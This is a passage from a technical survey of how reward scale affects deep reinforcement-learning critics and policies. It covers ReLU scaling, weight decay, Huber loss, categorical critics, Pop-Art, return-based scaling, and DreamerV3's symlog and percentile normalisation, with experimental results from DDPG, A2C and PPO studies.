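*ANS* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying every layer's weights by c^(1/n) multiplies the output of an n-layer network by c. The gradients for those weights then grow by a factor of c^(2 − 1/n). With one layer, both factors are c, as in the proof above. With three layers and c = 10, the weights grow 2.2 times and the gradients 46 times. Gradient descent would follow the same path only with starting weights 2.2 times larger and a learning rate about 22 times lower, and the bias terms would need a different rate in each layer.

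The size of a deep critic's initial estimates also matters, because it comes from the random starting weights and not from the reward scale. If the first estimate is 0.5, a target of 1 pushes it up, but a target of 0.1 pushes it down. Wu and colleagues use this point to explain why changing the reward scale, which can reverse the direction of a step, isn't the same as changing the critic's learning rate, which only changes the step's length.

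Programmers usually make the initial estimates small. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (Novati and Koumoutsakos, 2019) draws the initial output weights from a range of ±0.1/√128 for a layer with 128 inputs. If those inputs have a typical size of 0.2, the initial estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.01. This is small compared with rewards of 1, but about ten times the size of rewards of 0.001.

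### Errors compared with the gap between actions

An agent uses its critic to compare actions, so the critic's error matters relative to the difference between the actions' values. In the two-action problem with rewards c and 0, suppose each value estimate has an independent random error with standard deviation 0.01. The error in the estimated gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, while the true gap is c.

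A softmax policy divides this difference by the temperature α, so the errors shift its log-odds by about 0.014/α. The last two columns use α = 0.455c, which would give p = 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2, if the estimates were exact.

| Factor c | Chance that the worse action looks better | α | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.455 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.0455 | 0.3 |
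| 0.01 | 24% | 0.00455 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 47% | 0.000455 | 31 |

If the error were 1% of c instead of a fixed 0.01, every row would be the same as the first. An error proportional to c can still be a problem, but the problem is the same at every reward scale. In the three-state loop from *Reward Centering*, for example, the values were about 100 and differed by 1 or 2, so a 1% error would hide most of the difference.

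Scaling α in proportion to the rewards is the right correction when the values are exact, but the last column shows that here it also magnifies the effect of the noise. At c = 0.001 the policy takes one action almost every time, and which one it takes is nearly random. Leaving α at 0.455 would make both the noise and the gap negligible, so the agent would choose at random. Automatic tuning has the same problem, because it would raise α in response to the policy being too predictable, which would shrink both the noise and the gap relative to α.

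Initial errors fade where the agent has data. If each update removes 1% of the error, an error of 0.01 falls to 0.001 after 230 updates, so small rewards mainly delay when the better action stands out. Errors from random variation in the returns last longer, because this variation keeps moving the weights near the end of training. For a linear critic with one weight and targets whose standard deviation is c, the estimate under gradient descent fluctuates with a standard deviation of about c√(η/2), a fixed fraction of c. Adam divides the gradient by roughly c, which amounts to a learning rate of η/c, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(ηc/2). With η = 0.001, Adam's value is 0.022 when c = 1 and 0.0022 when c = 0.01, or about 2% and 22% of c.

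Such errors may be especially harmful in DDPG, whose actor outputs a single action and adjusts it in whichever direction increases the critic's estimate. If Adam trains the actor, it normalises away the size of the critic's slope, so the actor takes full-sized steps even where the slope is mostly noise. Novati and Koumoutsakos saw a similar problem in DDPG with ordinary experience replay, where the chosen actions swung between the extremes of their range, probably because the critic hadn't learned where the best action lay. They had already rescaled the rewards, so their result is evidence of how a poor critic affects DDPG, but not that small rewards make the critic poor.

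### Constants that fix a scale

Weight decay adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the critic's loss, where λ is a small constant. In a linear critic with one weight and a target of c, the estimate settles at c/(1 + λ), the same proportion of the target at every scale. The two-layer critic behaves differently. For a given product uv, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and it is then λuv. Minimising ½(c − uv)² + λuv gives

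uv = c − λ if c is greater than λ, and 0 otherwise.

With λ = 0.01, the critic learns 0.99 for a target of 1 and 0.09 for a target of 0.1. For any target of 0.01 or less, its best estimate is exactly zero. Novati and Koumoutsakos describe the same problem in practice. Depending on the size of the rewards, the penalty can be negligible or can dominate the error that the critic is trained to reduce. They couldn't drop the penalty because DDPG with ordinary replay needed weight decay to stay stable.

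The Huber loss, a common alternative to squared error, is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, often 1, which limits the influence of outliers. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10c with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always gives 0.5c. The risky action is worth c on average, so it is better at every reward scale. With a threshold of 1 and c = 0.1, all the errors are within the threshold and the critic learns the correct averages, 0.1 and 0.05. When c = 1, the rare reward of 10 produces an error above the threshold, so its gradient is no larger than that of an error of 1. The estimate q for the risky action settles where 0.9q = 0.1, at about 0.11, below the safe action's 0.5. More training doesn't help, because this estimate minimises the loss.

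Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. If rewards are small enough, clipping has no effect. If rewards are large, it shortens nearly every gradient, and plain gradient descent then moves the parameters a fixed distance per update, much as Adam does. If only rare, large errors produce gradients above the threshold, clipping biases the estimates in the same way as the Huber loss.

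A categorical critic has a fixed scale built into its output. It divides a fixed range of values into bins, outputs a probability for each bin, and estimates the value as the average of the bin centres weighted by those probabilities. HL-Gauss trains the critic by classification, turning each target into a narrow bell curve over the bins. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses such a critic, with 101 bins, to train language models. For mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, its range is −0.1 to 1.1. The range extends past the rewards because a bell curve centred on its edge would lose half its area.

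If a correct answer earned a reward of 10 instead, this critic could never predict more than about 1.1. If it earned 0.01, the rewards for right and wrong answers would be less than one bin apart. The width σ of the bell curve, 0.009 here, also affects how well the loss separates nearby values. For two values a distance d apart, the KL divergence between their bell curves is d²/(2σ²), or 0.6 for d = 0.01 and 0.006 for d = 0.001, so the loss hardly penalises confusing the closer pair. *Start Classifying* sets the range by hand for each task, using −1.1 to 2.2 when the model can receive bonuses for using tools.

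When the critic and the policy share a network, the program adds their losses after multiplying the critic's by another constant, a weight such as 0.5. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies the critic's squared error by c² and the policy's loss by c, or leaves the policy's loss unchanged if the program normalises advantages. If rewards become ten times larger, the weight must therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.05 with raw advantages, or to 0.005 with normalised ones, to keep the two losses in proportion. A similar imbalance can arise within a single critic that learns several reward functions at once. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that functions with larger rewards can dominate the shared network, though its experiments used rewards of similar size and showed no instability from this.

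Extra terms in the critic's loss can also add constants. *POISE* (2026) shapes the critic's curvature to make control smoother, and proves that its penalty grows by a factor of c², like the squared error, as long as a numerical safeguard isn't active. An earlier method, PAVE, penalises curvature only beyond a fixed margin, so the effect of that margin depends on the reward scale. *POISE* notes that even when the terms of the loss scale together, training isn't guaranteed to follow a scaled path. For example, the loss of the two-layer critic above also grows by exactly c² if the weights are rescaled to match, but its learning speed changes.

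### Early experiments on reward scale

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) tested the earlier advice to multiply DDPG's rewards by 0.1. The scaling showed no benefit on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and returns on HalfCheetah were much higher without it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by an overlapping group of researchers, tested a wider set of scales a month later with different code. Very small scales hurt DDPG on both robots, and on HalfCheetah it failed to learn at scales below 0.01. Scales of 1 and 10 often did well. Both studies therefore suggest that shrinking the rewards isn't a safe default, contrary to the earlier reports. Neither is strong evidence about any particular scale, because each average came from five runs, and both groups showed that two sets of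 five runs with identical settings could differ markedly.

A larger reward scale might slow the critic's learning. DDPG scored about 5,000 on HalfCheetah over 1,000 steps, or 5 per step, which corresponds to a value of about 1,000 with the study's γ of 0.995. Adam needs many updates to reach that value, which could explain why some groups had found a scale of 0.1 helpful. At a scale of 0.01 the same value is 10, still much larger than any plausible initial noise, but the differences between single actions and the returns of an agent early in training are far smaller and could be lost in that noise. The critic also had weight decay of 0.01, which could erase small differences while leaving the average value almost intact. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

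The paper did test layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each hidden layer to a standard size. Adding it changed which reward scales worked. The paper interprets this as a sign that the effect comes from deep networks and gradient-based training. This fits the analysis above, because scaling up the weights of normalised hidden layers no longer makes the estimates larger, so the output layer has to supply the scale.

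Wu and colleagues isolated the effect on the critic more cleanly. They multiplied the rewards by c when training the critic, then divided its estimates by c before the actor used them. The actor still received estimates of the usual size, so any change in results had to come from the critic. They tested this on simulated robots with DDPG and with A2C, a policy-gradient method. The changes were large, and on some tasks the agent went from learning nothing to performing well. Larger values of c generally helped, up to a point, as you would expect if part of the critic's error doesn't grow with the rewards.

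Wu and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on "dying" ReLUs. A ReLU that outputs 0 for every input receives no gradient and may stay that way. When targets shrink, training lowers the bias terms to reduce the outputs, which can push units into this state. In their A2C runs, a reward scale of 0.5 tended to leave more units inactive than larger scales did. Raising the learning rate also increased the number of inactive units. But dying units can't fully explain the effect, because results still depended on reward scale with Leaky ReLUs, which always pass on some gradient, and were worse than with ordinary ReLUs.

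The proposed remedy searches for a good reward scale during training. It multiplies the rewards by 8 for as long as returns improve, then reduces them in steps of 10%, adjusting the critic's weights at each change so that learning doesn't have to start again. Most searches reached a scale of 64 before starting to reduce it. With A2C, the average return rose from 1,133 to 3,690 on HalfCheetah and from 45 to 1,760 on a two-legged walker. These gains are somewhat inflated because the baseline used the original rewards with no tuning.

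### Critics with bounded norms

Since 2025, several new critics have limited the problem through their architecture. The gradient that reaches a hidden layer is roughly the error times the output weights. These designs use a classification loss to bound the error, and they also limit the weights. The gradient of a classification loss with respect to the network's outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, which has length at most √2 however large the rewards are. Limiting the weights isn't enough by itself. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that clipping a critic's weights bounds neither its gradients nor the changes in its estimates.

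*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update and also rescales the activations in each layer to length 1. Separate trainable factors set the scale. The algorithm trains a categorical critic with a classification loss and rescales the rewards. On 57 control tasks, it reached an average normalised score of 0.892 with one group of settings. Replacing the classification loss with squared error lowered this to 0.846, and leaving the rewards unscaled lowered it to 0.852, but the uncertainty in these averages is about as large as the differences. The effect is clearer on five standard locomotion tasks, where returns vary most. Squared error lowered the score on these tasks from 1.62 to 1.34, and unscaled rewards lowered it to 1.40.

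FlashSAC, the robot-control algorithm of Kim and colleagues, uses a similar design. They started with a plain network and added one component at a time, measuring the sizes of weights, activations and gradients during training. With all the components, these sizes stayed bounded and the critic's loss became better conditioned, meaning its curvature varied less between directions. The last addition, unit-length weights, brought only a modest gain. Neither team reports testing its algorithm with all the rewards multiplied by different factors, so the evidence that these critics tolerate different reward scales is indirect.

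A categorical critic still needs a range of values for its bins to cover. In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chang, Osa and Harada point out that no fixed range suits a whole training run, because returns grow as the policy improves. A range wide enough for the final policy gives the early one poor resolution. Their method learns both ends of the range, penalising its width but requiring it to contain nearly all of each target's bell curve. Without the penalty, the range grew without limit, because a critic with one enormous bin classifies every target correctly.

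On most of the 11 simulated control tasks, the learned range did about as well as a fixed range of −100 to 100, and on some humanoid tasks it did clearly better. Chang and colleagues also tried fixing the range at its final learned value from the start. This worked on two of four tasks, but worked less well on the two where the range had grown steadily. The method still depends partly on reward scale. The range's width is in points and the classification loss has no unit, so the weight between them depends on the size of the rewards, and they found this weight to be the method's most important setting. SimbaV2 and FlashSAC instead keep the range fixed and rescale the rewards to fit inside it.

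## Methods that normalise rewards and returns, and the scale each one keeps

SimbaV2 and FlashSAC measure the size of the rewards during training and divide by it. Many other algorithms do something similar so that the same settings can work on tasks whose rewards differ in size. Most of these methods still contain a constant in the original reward units, so the reward scale still matters wherever that constant takes effect.

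### Clipping rewards

The crudest method clips rewards instead of dividing them by a scale. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned many Atari games with the same settings, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much.

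If every nonzero reward is already larger than 1 in size, multiplying the rewards by 10 changes nothing after clipping. But the threshold of 1 is fixed in points, so rescaling smaller rewards can change the task. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.6. Multiplied by 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.06, and clipping doesn't change them. Multiplied by 10, they are 10 and 6, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better action.

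Clipping works surprisingly well in Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of handling scale, and clipping got the highest average score, although it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Many Atari games happen to reward an agent that just keeps scoring, but there is no reason to expect the same of robotics or trading tasks.

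### Dividing by a running standard deviation

PPO programs often keep a running discounted sum of rewards and divide each reward by the standard deviation σ of that sum, without subtracting the mean. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c also multiplies σ by c, so the ratio stays the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that, for the plain policy gradient, if the program standardises all the returns in each round of training, multiplying that round's rewards by any positive factor doesn't change the update.

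Some programs then clip the result. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which trains agents to play the online game Agar.io, limits normalised rewards to between −10 and 10. Because these limits apply after the division, they have no unit and cut off the same rewards at every scale. The only constants still measured in points are the starting value of σ and the small number that prevents division by zero.

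Dividing the rewards seems to help mostly through the critic. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that it helped a plain policy gradient when the critic got 1 or 10 updates per batch, but made no significant difference when the critic got 100. A critic needs more updates to reach large targets, and 100 are enough even when the rewards aren't divided.

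This method can fail when an agent becomes reliably good, because its returns then hardly vary. Suppose a categorical critic covers values from −5 to 5, and a balancing robot earns returns of about 100 with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by 1 leaves targets of about 100, far outside the critic's range. Lee and colleagues saw training collapse in this way on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. SimbaV2 therefore divides by σ or by the ratio of the largest return so far to the top of the critic's range, whichever is greater. In the example, the ratio is 100/5 = 20, which brings the targets down to about 5. Both σ and the ratio scale with the rewards, so the method is still scale-invariant. Removing the ratio lowered the average score on 21 easier tasks from 0.874 to 0.824.

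### Pop-Art

When the critic predicts normalised values, changing σ during training changes its predictions once they are converted back to points. If σ doubles, every converted prediction doubles, including those that were already right. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") to prevent this.

The critic's estimate has the form V(s) = σ[w·h(s) + d] + μ, where h(s) is the output of the last hidden layer, and w and d are the weights and bias of the final layer. When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm does three things:

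1. It updates the running mean μ′ = (1 − τ)μ + τY and the running mean square ν′ = (1 − τ)ν + τY², where τ is a small rate, and computes σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
2. It rewrites the final layer as w′ = (σ/σ′)w and d′ = (σd + μ − μ′)/σ′.
3. It takes an ordinary gradient step towards the normalised target (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the critic values some state at 0.5, and a target of 100 arrives from a different state. The new statistics are μ′ = 10 and σ′ = 30. Without step 2, the estimate for the first state would jump from 0.5 to 30 × 0.5 + 10 = 25. With step 2, the normalised output becomes −0.32, which converts back to 0.5. The new target is 3.0 in normalised units, and no reward, however large, could have pushed it above √((1 − τ)/τ) = 3. Because step 1 comes before the gradient step, a surprising reward can't cause an enormous update.

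Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that Pop-Art with plain gradient descent is equivalent to training on unnormalised targets and dividing the updates of all layers below the last by σ². This division corrects the problem in the two-layer critic, where the hidden weight's steps grew faster than the error. The last layer still takes larger steps when targets are larger, as it should, whereas Adam shrinks the last layer's steps too.

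On 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards, the typical gradient size of a DQN variant differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude. With Pop-Art, 95% of games fell within two orders of magnitude. Overall, the Pop-Art agent scored about the same as the agent trained on clipped rewards (the median difference was +0.4%), but scores changed a lot on individual games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly, but scored worse in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved.

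Pop-Art has a fixed scale because its statistics start at μ = 0 and σ = 1, in points. With τ = 0.0001, roughly the value used for Atari, and returns that vary by about 0.001, the starting value dominates σ for some 138,000 targets. Programs often set a lower limit on σ as well. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied rewards by a range of factors and scored agents from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. At a factor of 1,000, the policy-gradient method A2C scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. At small factors, both versions stayed near zero, and the starting value or lower limit of σ may explain why Pop-Art did not help there.

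### One scale for each task

Normalisation makes a larger difference when one network learns many tasks, because the task with the largest returns otherwise dominates the gradient. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games, with separate values of μ and σ for each game, and also used the normalised values in the policy's update. Normalisation raised the agent's median score from 0.3% to 107% of the human level with unclipped rewards, and from 60% to 111% with clipped rewards. It helps even with clipping because games differ in how often they give rewards, so their returns still differ in size.

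Every game then has a similar influence on the network. Like GRPO's separate σ for each prompt, this erases any difference in importance the designer meant the rewards to express. The designer has to restore that difference by weighting each task's updates after the division.

### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues found that the critic's loss could differ between Atari games by ten orders of magnitude. The loss is a squared error, so the errors themselves could differ by five orders of magnitude. They wanted a divisor that they could compute from rewards and returns alone, with nothing to tune.

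Their starting point is the critic's error, rearranged as

δ = R + γV′ − V = R + γ(V′ − V) − (1 − γ)V,

where R is the reward and V′ the value of the next state. They treat the three terms as independent, so that their variances add up, and use the statistics of returns in place of those of values. They also treat γ as random, because it drops to 0 on the last step of an episode. After they discard small terms and constant factors, what remains is

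σ² = Var[R] + Var[γ]·E[G²].

The second term accounts for the end of an episode, when the value falls to zero and the error can be as large as a whole return. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, with no discounting. The rewards don't vary, so dividing by their standard deviation would mean dividing by zero. Here Var[γ] is 0.0099 and the average squared return is 3,383.5, which gives σ = 5.8. Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns would also avoid the zero, but it ignores the order of rewards, and a return that changes smoothly from step to step is much easier to learn than one that jumps around.

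The algorithm divides every error by σ or 0.01, whichever is larger. This lower limit is about the size of the noise in an untrained critic's estimates and is the method's fixed scale. For the first large reward of a run, the algorithm also computes σ on the current batch alone and uses that value if it is larger.

The scaled error is the same whatever c is, but the critic still predicts values in points. Schaul and colleagues chose this deliberately, since other parts of an agent may need the true values. With plain gradient descent, however, dividing the error by σ makes the critic learn more slowly when rewards are larger. If the linear critic described earlier closes 1% of the distance to its target per update when σ = 1, it closes only 0.1% when rewards and σ are ten times larger, and needs about 2,300 updates instead of 230 to get 90% of the way. Without the division, the linear critic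 would be equivariant to reward scale, closing 1% per update in both cases.

With a single value estimate, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to scores across the 57 games. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam, which already cancels most of the effect of a constant scaling factor. They couldn't test this by replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, because the agent then played at about chance level whatever the learning rate.

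They then gave the network ten heads, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards, and let the agent choose which head to follow in each episode. The ten heads did no better than one without scaling, but scores rose substantially by every measure once scaling was added. Adam can't help much here because it rescales the summed gradient in the shared layers, where the heads with the largest losses already dominate. The experiment used one run per game, but the gain appeared across the whole set of games.

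### When the statistics drift

A running average has to discount old data at some rate, and every rate has a drawback. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets to zero when it reaches a million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. In the ten-head experiment, Pop-Art's statistics, which are based mostly on recent data, jumped at each reset, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling stayed stable because it averages over all the data since the start.

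The estimate of σ can also adapt too slowly. If rewards shrink tenfold halfway through a run, a σ computed over all the data is still about 0.7 times its old value at the end, when it should be 0.1 times. *K-Score* (2026) raises the same concern about running means and standard deviations in general, since the rewards an agent receives change as its policy does. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

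Schaul and colleagues warn against dividing the critic's errors by their own recent size, because the errors shrink as the critic improves and the division then magnifies whatever noise is left. In their demonstration, a linear model learned to predict a constant zero from random inputs. Plain gradient descent settled on the right answer. Dividing by recent errors made learning faster at first, but then the error repeatedly jumped a thousandfold.

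The effect is milder when PPO standardises the advantages in each batch. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, so that the updates shrink too. Standardising keeps the advantages at full size even when they are mostly residuals. In the paper's experiments, removing this step gave similar training reward and better results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

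### DreamerV3's lower limit

Rare rewards also make normalisation difficult. If an agent's measured returns are tiny, the designer may have chosen a small unit, or the agent may not have found the rewards yet. The program should scale the returns up in the first case, but in the second this would amplify noise when the agent most needs to explore.

DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment and practises on those predictions, resolves this by never scaling up. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, divide its advantages by

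max(1, S),

where S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. Using percentiles stops a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. The weight on the entropy bonus is always 0.0003, and with this and its other settings fixed, the agent did well on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to robot control and Minecraft.

In the original units, the scheme is equivalent to a temperature of 0.0003 × max(1, S). When S is above 1, this temperature grows with the rewards, as the scaling law requires. When S is below 1, the temperature stays at 0.0003 points, so the absolute size of the rewards matters again. In the two-action problem with rewards c and 0, the best policy takes the good action 97% of the time at c = 0.001 and 58% of the time at c = 0.0001. The lower limit of 1 therefore affects the final policy only when rewards are very small. It also lets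 the entropy bonus keep the agent exploring when the agent has found no reward and its returns consist of errors of about 0.0001. Without the limit, the program would scale those errors up to about 1, more than 3,000 times the entropy weight.

Hafner and colleagues say they found no settings for the alternatives to return normalisation that worked across all their tasks. They report that one alternative, setting a target entropy, explored slowly when rewards were rare. When they removed components of their method one at a time on 14 tasks, return normalisation was among the most important.

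### Symlog

For the critic, DreamerV3 avoids running statistics altogether and compresses large numbers with a fixed function,

symlog(x) = sign(x) log(|x| + 1).

Multiplying a large return by 10 adds only about 2.3 to the result. Multiplying a small return by 10 multiplies the result by nearly 10, because the function is nearly a straight line there. The "+1", which is measured in points, sets the border between small and large returns.

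Training a critic to predict the average of symlog(x) can rank actions wrongly, much as the Huber loss does. In the earlier example, the risky action gives a reward of 10c with probability 0.1, for an average of c, and the safe action always gives 0.5c. At c = 0.1, the critic's estimate for the risky action, converted back from symlog, is 0.07, above the safe action's 0.05. At c = 1, the estimate is 0.27, below the safe action's 0.5, so the critic wrongly ranks the safe action higher.

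DreamerV3 avoids this with a categorical critic whose bins are evenly spaced on the symlog scale, from −20 to 20. A "twohot" encoding splits each target's weight between the two nearest bins, and the critic averages the bins' positions in points, which gives the correct mean. But the bins near zero are a fixed distance apart. With 255 bins, the first above zero is at 0.17, so returns of 0.01 and 0.006 differ only in whether that bin gets 5.9% or 3.5% of the weight.

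The successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), keeps this critic but drops the division by S. It updates the policy using only the sign of each advantage, so any positive c cancels in that update, however small. But an advantage of 0.001 then counts as much as one of 1,000, even if the smaller one is just noise.

The table compares the methods on two actions worth c and 0.6c, each taken half the time. It shows the gap between the two actions' values after rescaling. For Pop-Art, it uses the lower limit on σ from Schaul and colleagues' experiments.

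| Method | c = 0.001 | c = 1 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Clipping rewards to ±1 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pop-Art, σ at least 0.001 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Return-based scaling, σ at least 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 | 2 |
| DreamerV3's range, at least 1 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Symlog | 0.0004 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sign of the advantage | 2 | 2 | 2 |

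### Trying the same tricks in PPO

DreamerV3 changed many things at once, so it was unclear how much its normalisation would help another algorithm. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and tests them on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks.

With clipped Atari rewards, PPO did about as well with the techniques as without them. With unclipped rewards, where the highest possible scores range from 10 to 89 million, the techniques recovered most of the performance PPO had lost, though clipping still worked slightly better. On the control tasks, whose returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, the techniques made PPO worse. Symlog mattered most by far, while twohot encoding tended to hurt performance, even when combined with symlog.

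The technique that helped most acts on the critic, which makes sense because PPO usually standardises its advantages. A constant factor therefore already cancels in the policy's update, but not in the critic's targets. The test is less informative about dividing by max(1, S). Sullivan and colleagues report that this division worked best together with the usual standardisation, which cancels any factor that all the advantages in a batch share, including 1/max(1, S).

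A method can raise scores and still be harder to use. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO more than 4.3 million times on five simulated robots, varying two learning rates, the entropy weight and a setting for estimating returns. They define sensitivity as the average score with settings tuned for each task, minus the average score with the best single group of settings for all tasks. An algorithm that scores 0.9 with separate tuning and 0.7 with shared settings has a sensitivity of 0.2.

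Every form of advantage normalisation tested raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. Ordinary standardisation raised the score more than the sensitivity, so the best shared settings also improved. Dividing by the percentile range, with or without the lower limit, raised the sensitivity more than the score, so the best shared settings did worse than in PPO without normalisation. This is the opposite of what DreamerV3's scheme is meant to achieve. Symlog lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity slightly.

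I would not read this as a refutation of DreamerV3.

Five robots are a narrow sample, and Adkins and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards may not have differed enough in size to reveal a benefit from symlog. The smallest entropy weight they tried was 0.001, more than three times DreamerV3's. But the result is still evidence against the common assumption that normalising always makes an algorithm easier to tune.

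Luo also tested a different approach, an update rule called Disco103 that was discovered by automated search. The rule has a memory that persists from one update to the next. On a simple game of catching a falling ball, it scored at least 0.8 with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that score only with factors from 1 to 1,000, so the rule needed its memory to learn from small rewards.
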